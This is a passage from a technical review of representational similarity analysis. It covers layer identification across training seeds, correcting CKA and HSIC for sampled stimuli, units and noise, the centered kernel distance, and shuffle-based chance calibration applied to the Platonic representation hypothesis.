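The identification test can have high accuracy even when seeds differ greatly. For example, the last two layers of one instance might have an RDM correlation of 0.80, while the last layer correlates at 0.67 between instances and at 0.60 with the second-to-last layer of another instance. The two layers within an instance are then more alike than the same layer in two instances, as Mehrer and colleagues sometimes found. Identification can still succeed because it compares only 0.67 with 0.60. Averaging over nine instances raises these correlations to about 0.80 and 0.71 if the second-to-last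 layer is equally consistent between seeds.

### Two details of the seed test

Errors in this test may also depend on how similar a layer's RDMs are across instances. Lin and Kriegeskorte point out that Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity rank candidates identically when all the matrices contain the same set of values. Individual transformed matrices meet this condition, but their averages do not. When a layer's RDMs differ across instances, averaging them produces a matrix whose values vary less, and this matrix can be closer to a noisy RDM in Euclidean distance even if it correlates less with it.

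For example, suppose the individual matrices of an early layer correlate at 0.95 between instances and those of a late layer at 0.67. After the mean is subtracted and each matrix is scaled to length 1, the averages over nine instances have lengths of 0.98 and 0.84. A noisy matrix from the early layer might correlate at 0.35 with the early average and at 0.30 with the late one. Its squared Euclidean distances to them are 1.27 and 1.20, so the test would assign it to the late layer, whereas matching by correlation would assign it to the early one. This follows from the geometry of averages, and the paper does not report how often such mismatches occur. Scaling the averages to equal length would avoid the problem.

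The type of noise also matters. Lin and Kriegeskorte added noise to the distances, whereas activation noise enters the patterns and affects every distance that involves the same image. If activation noise is independent and equal across images, and the signal is weak, the 62 noisiest directions of a 62-image RDM contain about 52% of the error variance. With independent noise on each distance, any 62 directions contain about 3%. RDM whitening could not improve data with this second kind of noise, since the errors are already uncorrelated, and there is no upward bias for crossvalidation to remove. The threshold of 0.2 therefore cannot be translated into a level of dropout or injected noise.

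*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (Lin, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, repeats the test on networks trained with different amounts of dropout. Dropout during training changes what the networks learn, as the earlier results on seed agreement showed, so this version doesn't test measurement noise either.

The two main experiments have complementary designs.

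| | Schütt and colleagues | Lin and Kriegeskorte |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | One AlexNet | Ten seeds of All-CNN-C |
| Noise | Added to the voxel signals | Added to the distances |
| Distances | Crossnobis | Ranked, without crossvalidation of patterns |
| Candidates | Layers of the same network | Layers averaged over nine other instances |
| Outcome | How often a wrong layer wins significantly | How often the nearest layer is the right one |

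Neither experiment shows whether crossvalidated distances help identify a layer in a network trained from another seed. A direct test would run several noisy passes through each of several instances, compute one crossvalidated RDM per layer and instance, and compare RDMs only between instances. Repeating the test with ordinary distances, and with and without RDM whitening, would separate the effect of crossvalidation from that of whitening. Reporting which layers the method confuses would also help, because mistaking layer 8 for layer 9 is a much smaller error than mistaking it for layer 1.

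### Errors that two layers share

Noise in one layer of a network passes on to the next, so two layers' RDMs from the same noisy pass have related errors. These errors make the layers look alike even if their true geometries differ. This problem does not arise when comparing layers from different instances. Lin and Kriegeskorte warn that comparisons between brain regions also need independent data because the regions' activity fluctuates together. They cite a 2015 fMRI study, *Visual representations are dominated by intrinsic fluctuations correlated between areas*.

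Crossvalidating each layer's distances does not solve this. Suppose that all stimuli have the same true pattern, that noise enters one layer, and that the next layer only rotates its input. The crossvalidated distances correctly average zero in both layers. But in any particular experiment, the distance estimates have the same errors in both layers, so the cosine between the two RDMs is exactly 1 even though they contain only noise.

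With a real signal, the size of the problem depends on how much of the error the layers share. Let ρ be the correlation between the true distances in two layers, and let c be the correlation between their errors. If the true distances have variance A in each layer and the errors have variance B, and the two are unrelated, the expected correlation between the measured RDMs is approximately

(ρA + cB)/(A + B).

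Measuring the layers in separate passes makes c zero. The table gives an example with A = B = 1 and c = 0.8 for layers measured in the same passes.

| Comparison | True correlation | Same passes | Separate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 5 and 6 of one instance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Layer 6 of two instances | 0.6 | Not applicable | 0.3 |

An analyst who used the same passes for both layers would compare 0.5 with 0.3 and conclude that two layers of one instance are more alike than the same layer in two instances. The true values, 0.2 and 0.6, show the opposite. Separate passes give 0.1 and 0.3, which are too low but have the right ratio. Half of each RDM's variance here is noise, so its reliability is 0.5, and dividing by √(0.5 × 0.5) recovers 0.2 and 0.6. The same division would turn the 0.5 from shared passes into 1 instead of 0.2.

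Crossvalidated distances need two passes for each layer, so a comparison of two layers needs at least four. The analyst can use two of the four passes for one layer and the remaining two for the other, then average over all six possible assignments. More passes also reduce the error directly. If averaging lowered B from 1 to 0.1, the correlation from shared passes would fall from 0.5 to about 0.25, close to the true value of 0.2.

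For a question about an architecture, taking the two layers from different instances, as the previous section recommended, also removes the shared noise. Separate passes are the right choice for studying one particular network, because the analyst wants to measure that network's peculiarities too. The AlexNet simulations had no shared noise, because only the data were noisy and all candidate RDMs came from noise-free activations.

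### Benchmarks for similarity measures

Recent benchmarks cover many more networks and measures than these experiments, but they are designed to answer broader questions than which layer an RDM came from. *ReSi* (representational similarity, 2024) applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using networks that process images, language or graphs. For some tests, its designers trained networks under deliberately different conditions and checked on validation data that the networks behaved as intended. A good measure should detect those differences from the activations alone. ReSi only compares networks that process the same type of data, and is meant as a foundation to which others can add measures and tests.

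Other tests check whether differences between representations correlate with differences in accuracy or outputs. In 2026, new measures set records on these tests for both language and vision networks. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) adapted CKA and a related measure, distance correlation, using random walks between stimuli, and evaluated the adapted measures on *ReSi* with 14 architectures trained on 7 datasets.

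They start with the centered similarity matrix G from the definition of linear CKA, multiply it by a small positive number a, and add 1/K to every entry, where K is the number of stimuli. The resulting matrix P has no negative entries and each row sums to 1, so its entries can serve as probabilities of stepping from one stimulus to another. Raising P to the power t gives the probabilities for a walk of t steps. The new measure, multi-scale CKA, compares these matrices for two networks.

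Multi-scale CKA equals ordinary CKA computed from Gᵗ instead of G. This is because the rows and columns of G sum to zero, so the constant part of P does not mix with G in the multiplication, and centering then removes it. Raising G to the power t raises the variance of each principal component to the same power, so the largest components get more weight.

Suppose two networks share their largest component, with a variance of 4, and each also has an unrelated component with a variance of 2. Ordinary linear CKA is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80. With t = 2, the variances become 16 and 4, and the score rises to 256/(256 + 16) = 0.94. Chen and Bonner found that high-variance components tend to be more reproducible across seeds, so this weighting should often increase agreement between instances. It could also make different layers look more alike if they share their largest components, so a higher score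 between seeds would not by itself mean better layer identification.

Khandait and Gerken also combine several layers of a network by multiplying the layers' matrices P, then compare whole networks instead of individual layers. They build on alternating diffusion, which treats the layers as different views of the same input and suppresses variation that appears in only one view. Its guarantee holds only if this variation is independent between views. Noise that passes from layer to layer violates this condition, as does a peculiarity of one seed that persists through several layers. The product of the matrices can preserve both as if they were shared information about the stimuli.

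The new formulas also use a single similarity matrix for each layer, without correcting for activation noise. An analyst could replace that matrix with a crossvalidated one, using separate passes for different layers. The records on accuracy and outputs do not show whether this would improve layer identification, because a measure can track differences in behavior without being the best at matching layers from noisy passes.

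## Correcting similarity scores for sampled stimuli, sampled units and chance

Even in a network without noise, where crossvalidation changes nothing, similarity scores can be very inaccurate. Suppose two layers have 1,000 units each and every activation is an independent random number. The layers are unrelated, but their linear CKA is about 0.91 with 100 stimuli, 0.5 with 1,000 and 0.09 with 10,000.

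HSIC is inflated for much the same reason as ordinary distances, which include products of a repeat with itself. HSIC includes products for each stimulus paired with itself. A pattern's inner product with itself is positive in every network, so these products make any two networks look alike. Units cause a related problem, because the denominator of CKA contains the HSIC of each layer with itself, which pairs every unit with itself. In each case, the remedy is to leave out the terms that pair a repeat, stimulus or unit with itself.

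| What coincides | Effect of leaving these terms in | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat with itself | Noise raises distances | Crossvalidation |
| A stimulus with itself | HSIC is too high, so unrelated layers look similar | Stimulus-corrected HSIC |
| A unit with itself | The HSIC of a layer with itself is too high, which lowers CKA | Unit-corrected HSIC |

The WUC corrects only for repeats, so it would give the unrelated random layers the same high scores as linear CKA.

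### Leaving out each stimulus's similarity to itself

Song and colleagues published the standard correction for stimuli in 2012. In the notation of *Centered Kernel Distance*, M is the number of stimuli and N the number of units, and the formulas below use the same letters. Let A and B be the two networks' matrices of inner products between patterns, each divided by the number of units, with the diagonal entries set to zero. The corrected estimate is

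HSIC = [tr(AB) + ab/((M − 1)(M − 2)) − 2c/(M − 2)] / (M(M − 3)),

where a and b are the sums of all entries of A and B, and c is the sum of all entries of the matrix product AB. The first term adds up the products of matching entries. The other two replace the usual centering, which would bring the coinciding stimuli back in. The formula needs at least four stimuli.

A case with four photographs and one unit per network shows the effect. The first network's unit responds with 1 to two photographs and −1 to the other two. The second network's unit does the same for two photographs chosen at random. In two of the six equally likely choices, the networks have identical geometries, and in the other four the units are uncorrelated.

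| | Identical (2 of 6) | Uncorrelated (4 of 6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected HSIC | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Corrected HSIC | 2.67 | −1.33 | 0 |

The networks are unrelated by design, so the corrected similarity estimates should average zero. Some estimates must therefore be negative, as with crossvalidated distances.

Debiased CKA uses the corrected HSIC in both the numerator and the denominator. According to Chun and colleagues, this is now the common version in deep learning and neuroscience. It gives a score near zero for the unrelated random layers, however many units they have.

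### Leaving out each unit's covariance with itself

Debiased CKA can still be much too low if the analyst reads only some of the units. The reason is easier to see when HSIC is written in terms of units instead of stimuli, as the average squared covariance between a unit from one layer and a unit from the other. When a layer is compared with itself, some of these pairs contain the same unit twice. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually much larger than its covariance with other units.

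Chun and colleagues tested an example in which two populations of units respond to 300-dimensional random inputs. Both populations have the same distribution of units, so their true CKA is 1. If every unit has variance 1, the squared covariance of two different units averages 1/300, or 0.0033. With 200 units, 200 of the 40,000 pairs in CKA's denominator match a unit with itself. These pairs add 0.005 to the average, raising it from 0.0033 to 0.0083. The numerator is unaffected because it compares units from different samples. The score is therefore 0.0033/0.0083 = 0.40 instead of 1, even with unlimited stimuli.

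In general, Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is approximately the true value multiplied by

1/√[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/N₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/N₂)],

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensionalities of the two complete representations. The factor does not depend on how similar the representations are. It approaches zero when the dimensionality is much larger than the number of units read.

Their correction leaves out the pairs that match a unit with itself. This makes every HSIC term unbiased, but the resulting CKA still has a small bias because it divides one HSIC estimate by the square root of the product of two others. In the tests, this bias was much smaller than the bias from sampling units.

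The main test used recordings from two monkeys that viewed about 20,000 photographs. Electrodes covered three visual areas, which process images in the order V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). The researchers randomly split the electrodes from one area in one animal into two groups. The true CKA between these groups should be 1 on average. The uncorrected and debiased scores were far too low and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, whereas the unit-corrected score was close to 1 even with very few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

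The correction also changed how the researchers interpreted comparisons with two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S. Relative to the similarity between the two monkeys, the networks matched V1, V4 and IT about equally well. The networks' best layers matched IT less well than V1, but the similarity between the monkeys was also lower in IT, by a similar factor, so the weaker match does not necessarily mean that the networks are poor models of IT. For V4 and IT, the uncorrected and debiased scores were still rising when the researchers used every available electrode.

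If the same units appear on both sides of a comparison, the numerator needs the correction too. Chun and colleagues met this case when they compared one brain area's responses on two trials. It also arises in comparisons of two noisy passes through the same layer of one network.

### When a network's units count as a sample

An analyst can read every unit of a network, so the unit correction may not apply, and the true value of the score depends on whether it does. For two random layers with as many units as stimuli, uncorrected CKA is about 0.5. Chun and colleagues take the true value to be 0 and discuss 0.5 as an overestimate, whereas *Centered Kernel Distance* derives the same formula but takes the true value to be 1 and treats 0.5 as an underestimate.

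Both can be right. If the units are fixed and the number of stimuli grows, the measured correlations between units in the two layers go to 0, and so does CKA. If the stimuli are fixed and the number of units grows, all stimuli end up equally far apart in both layers, so the geometries become identical and CKA goes to 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the 2024 study that recommended debiased CKA, found a score of zero for random matrices of any width and concluded that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of units. Chun and colleagues object to this conclusion because it holds only when the true CKA is zero.

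*Centered Kernel Distance* does not specify when a fully readable layer counts as a sample, but its sampling model and experiments imply an answer. The model treats each unit as an independent draw from a distribution of possible units. This holds in the experiments with random networks, where the weights of every hidden unit come from a normal distribution. The true similarity there is that of two infinitely wide layers, so even a completely read layer is a sample. In the experiments with trained networks, the researchers draw units from a layer of 1,536 and use the complete layer as the reference.

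In a trained network, the units are a sample only if the analyst uses only a subset of them or makes a claim about a hypothetical wider layer. For a wider layer, the assumption that units are drawn independently is doubtful, because training adjusts the units of a layer together and a new seed changes them all at once. Correcting for sampled units therefore does not replace training the network from several seeds.

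Applying the unit correction to a complete layer can cause errors, because the correction depends on the choice of axes. Suppose one layer has two units with variances of 2 and 0, and another layer is the same representation rotated by 45 degrees, so that both units have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated. With unlimited stimuli, the HSIC of each layer with itself is 1. The unit correction keeps only the covariance between the two units, so it gives 0 for the first layer and 1 for the second, although the distances between stimuli are the same in both. When the analyst has measured every unit and wants to draw conclusions only about that layer, stimulus-corrected HSIC is the appropriate estimate.

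### A distance with an unbiased estimator

No correction can make CKA itself completely unbiased when units are sampled. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves this with a pair of populations. Every unit in the first population has the same response curve, called type 1. In the second, a share p of the units are type 1 and the rest have an unrelated curve, type 2. The analyst doesn't know p and has to estimate the similarity from N units of the second population.

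| Measure | True value |
|---|---|
| CKA | p/√(2p² − 2p + 1) |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 2 − 2√p |
| Squared CKD | 2(1 − p)² |

Only the number of type 1 units in the sample is informative about p. The probability of each possible number is a polynomial in p. For example, the probability that both of two sampled units are of type 1 is p². The expected value of any estimator is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is also a polynomial. The true CKA and the squared Procrustes distance are not polynomials in p, so no estimator's expected value can match them over a range of values of p. The squared CKD is a polynomial in p, and two units are enough to estimate it without bias. In this example, the estimate is 2 if neither sampled unit is of type 1, which happens with probability (1 − p)², and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2(1 − p)².

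The squared CKD is the sum of each layer's HSIC with itself, minus twice the HSIC between the two layers. The unbiased estimator uses the unit-corrected HSIC for each layer with itself and the stimulus-corrected HSIC between the layers. The computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of units.

An important disadvantage of CKD, which the paper acknowledges, is that it isn't normalized, so it depends on the overall scale of the activations. If one network is a copy of another with all activations doubled, their CKA is 1, but their squared CKD is nine times the HSIC of the original network with itself. This would matter when networks trained from two different seeds learn the same geometry at different scales. The analyst could first scale each layer to the same total variance, but the scaling factor is an estimate, so the result would no longer be exactly unbiased.

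The estimated squared CKD can also be negative, and when an analyst compares many networks, the estimates may violate the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two networks cannot exceed the distance via a third. The paper corrects this by collecting the HSIC estimates for all pairs of networks in one matrix and setting its negative eigenvalues to zero. This introduces a small bias but never increases the total squared error of the matrix. It also gives each network a position in space that reproduces the corrected distances exactly, so analysts can apply standard clustering methods.

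### How many stimuli and units to use

The main theorem in *Centered Kernel Distance* limits how much the estimate varies between samples. If ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ for layers with N₁ and N₂ sampled units, the variance of the estimated squared CKD is at most

C × (CKD² × ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the activations are. The proof considers two random selections of stimuli and units. Their results are related only if they have a stimulus or a unit in common, and the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/M and 1/N.

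This rate does not depend on the number of input dimensions. By contrast, estimating how a single unit responds to every possible image becomes very hard in high dimensions. For a response with limited smoothness in 98 dimensions, the standard error rate would be M^(−0.02), so halving the error would take 2⁵⁰ times as many images. Comparing two geometries is easier because it doesn't require knowing the response to every image. However, the theorem gives only the rate, and the constant in the proof is far too large to provide useful error bars.

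Adding stimuli without adding units soon stops helping, as the values of ε show.

| Stimuli | Units per layer | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.003 |

The researchers therefore recommend keeping M close to N, unless one is much harder to increase than the other. This advice assumes that the units are a sample. If the analyst uses every unit in a layer and makes claims only about that layer, the terms for units disappear and adding stimuli continues to help.

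They first tested the theory on random networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions. The variance stayed within the predicted rate. The estimates became more accurate with more dimensions because the networks' true CKD was smaller, which shrinks the first term of the bound.

They then trained convolutional networks on ImageNet for two passes through the images, varying the amount of Gaussian noise added after each convolution from network to network. The training objective was to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. For the comparison, they read the second-to-last layer without adding noise there. The variance again followed the predicted rate for ImageNet photographs, for pictures of objects on a white background, which the networks had not seen in training, and for the monkey recordings that Chun and colleagues had used. The networks differed by design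 in their training noise, so we can learn little from these results about differences between seeds.

A final test examined whether a small sample ranked the distances between ten systems in the same order as the full data. The systems were four networks and three brain areas in each of two monkeys. Using 100 stimuli and 100 units worked about as well as, or better than, using ten times as many of only one. CKD reproduced its full-data ranking more reliably than CKA did, especially with small samples. This is only limited support for CKD, because brain signals and network activations have different scales, and large differences in scale are easy to reproduce even when they carry no information about the arrangement of the stimuli.

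The recommended way to compute error bars is to resample stimuli and units together. Resampling becomes unreliable when the true CKD is at or near zero, because the first term of the bound vanishes and the estimate no longer varies in the usual way. Testing whether two networks have exactly the same geometry therefore requires another method, such as a permutation test.

### One noisy pass or two

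Leaving out coinciding terms can also remove bias from activation noise. *Centered Kernel Distance* shows that its estimator stays unbiased with a single noisy response to each stimulus, provided that the noise is independent across units, stimuli and networks. Crossvalidated distances need two repeats even with independent noise, because a squared distance multiplies each unit's noise by itself. The CKD estimator multiplies only responses to different stimuli and, within a layer, multiplies these products together only when they come from different units, so it never multiplies a noise value by itself.

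Dropout in the layer under study meets these conditions if every image gets its own mask, but not if all images share one. A shared mask scales up all expected inner products equally, which changes CKD but not CKA.

The one-pass result depends on leaving out pairs of identical units, which is wrong when the analyst treats the layer as complete rather than as a sample. Such a layer needs two passes even if the noise is independent across units. The analyst can compute one inner-product matrix from each pass and use the stimulus-corrected HSIC between the two matrices to estimate the layer's HSIC with itself. This follows from the paper's two-pass estimator, described next, if one keeps the pairs of identical units that it removes.

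Noise that is correlated across units, such as noise from an earlier layer, is a bigger problem. Suppose two units have a covariance of 0.2 across stimuli and their noise within a pass has a covariance of 0.3. This pair should contribute 0.2² = 0.04 to HSIC.

| Data | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| One pass | (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25 |
| Average of two passes | (0.2 + 0.15)² = 0.12 |
| Average of ten passes | (0.2 + 0.03)² = 0.05 |
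| Each unit from a different pass | 0.2² = 0.04 |

Adding stimuli or units does not reduce this bias. The bias can also be negative, for example when a noise covariance of −0.2 cancels the signal. Averaging over passes reduces the bias gradually. The two-pass estimator removes it by always taking the two units from different passes, and then averages over both ways of assigning the passes.

The paper states that two repeats are necessary and sufficient when noise is correlated, and proves that they are sufficient. Intuitively, they are necessary because a single pass cannot distinguish a fluctuation shared by two units from an image feature that both respond to. In simulations, the bias of the one-pass method grew with the noise correlation, while the two-pass estimator stayed unbiased. Correlated noise still makes the two-pass estimate more variable, even when the two networks have identical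 mean responses.

When two networks run separately, the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, so only the HSIC of each network with itself has to be computed across different passes. Two layers of the same network share noise within a pass, so the HSIC between them also has to be computed across different passes.

### Finding the chance level by shuffling stimuli

These corrections apply only to HSIC. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes a method that works for any similarity measure. It compares the observed score with scores obtained when the two networks' stimuli no longer correspond.

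The analyst keeps the first network's patterns in place and randomly reorders the second network's, so that the pattern for a cat might be paired with the pattern for a truck. This preserves the geometry of each network but destroys any relation between them. After 200 such shuffles, the analyst sorts the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. At a significance level of 5%, the threshold τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

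(score − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the real score does not exceed τ. A score of 0.55 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.1 if the threshold is 0.5.

For linear CKA, the average over all shuffles is exactly √(D₁D₂)/(M − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensionalities of the two layers' measured patterns. This equals the first layer's score with the equal-distance null model multiplied by the second layer's score with it. With 1,000 images, the chance level is 0.05 for two layers with a dimensionality of 50 each and 0.50 for two layers with a dimensionality of 500 each. With stimulus-corrected HSIC, the numerator instead averages exactly zero over all shuffles, as in the example with four photographs.

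Wider layers tend to have more effective dimensions, so they look more alike by chance. Gröger and colleagues prove that this inflation also occurs when two layers are related. In their example, each activation combines a random signal shared by both layers with random variation of its own. If each part accounts for half of the variance, the true CKA is 0.25. The approximate values below come from the expected covariances in that example.

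| Units per stimulus | Uncorrected CKA | Average after shuffling | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Rescaling recovers the true value at every width, although the actual calibrated score is slightly lower because τ lies slightly above the average shuffled score. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA agreed closely with debiased CKA. They also compared pretrained vision networks of different widths on the same 1,024 images and found that the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

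Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and the highest of 144 chance scores is usually well above their average. Calibrating each comparison separately is not enough, since about seven of the 144 would exceed a 5% threshold by chance. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the highest score, and repeat this to get a threshold for the maximum. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, the uncorrected maximum rose with depth, while the calibrated maximum stayed stable.

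### What remained of convergence between models

Gröger and colleagues used this method to test the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some process images and others text. Larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, so chance alone could produce such a trend.

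The test repeated the original procedure with 1,024 image-text pairs. It covered 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, with up to eight units per stimulus. With eight units per stimulus, two layers of independent random units would have a CKA of 0.89. The table shows how strongly the highest score across layers correlated with the capability of the language model. The neighborhood measures compare the ten stimuli closest to each stimulus in the two models.

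| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbors | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Debiased CKA already corrects for the sampling of stimuli, yet it still rose with capability until calibration also accounted for the search for the best layers. The neighborhood measures changed little because their chance level is low and does not depend on width. With ten neighbors and 1,024 stimuli, two unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbors.

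After calibration, all 204 combinations were still significantly more similar than chance, for both CKA and shared neighbors. The evidence that overall geometry becomes more similar as models improve largely disappeared, although correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 remained. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, according to which models increasingly agree on which stimuli are neighbors. The models did not agree on exact distances at this scale, and many combinations were no more similar than chance under a version of CKA that counts only very close stimuli.

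A comparison of video and language models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability, while agreement on neighbors increased for the two largest video models.

### Chance calibration and sampled units

*Centered Kernel Distance* says that this kind of calibration addresses overconfident claims about similarity but does not account for "fundamentally biased subsampling of stimuli or neural space". The paper argues that an unbiased estimator avoids this problem.

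The objection is correct for sampled units. In the example with 300 dimensions, two perfectly aligned populations had a CKA of 0.40 because the analyst read only 200 units from each. With 10,000 stimuli, shuffling would give scores of about 0.01, so the calibrated score would still be about 0.4. Shuffling measures how high a score can get by chance, which doesn't tell the analyst how far a real relation has been underestimated.

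An experiment by Gröger and colleagues bears on this objection, although it was published earlier. They compared their method with the unit-corrected CKA in simulations with a shared signal and independent noise in every unit. The unit-corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above the calibrated and debiased scores. They explain that it corrects for a dependence between units that their data did not contain. The result for a single noisy pass suggests a further explanation. The unit correction removes noise that is independent across units, and the remaining signal is the same in both layers, so a score near 1 is correct for the signal alone. The calibrated score differs because it treats the complete patterns as the representation, including the part specific to each layer.

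For this reason the objection is weaker against the test of the Platonic hypothesis than against a study of brain recordings. Gröger and colleagues used every dimension of the representations they extracted, so only the stimuli were a sample, unless the claim is about hypothetical wider models. An unbiased estimator also assumes that the stimuli are independent draws from the population of interest. If half the photographs show dogs, both methods estimate the networks' similarity for a population in which half the images show dogs.

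The shuffling test is also of limited use for networks that differ only in their seed, because it tests whether two networks are related at all, which is rarely in doubt for two instances with the same training. A permutation test for a CKD of zero instead tests whether the networks differ at all.

However, a more selective shuffle could be informative. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped stimuli require shuffles that respect the groups. In the experiment by Mehrer and colleagues, an unrestricted shuffle would break up the ten image categories, so agreement on how the categories are arranged could alone make the result significant. Shuffling images only within each category would leave the category centroids unchanged. A score above the resulting threshold would then be evidence that two seeds also agree on how to arrange individual images.
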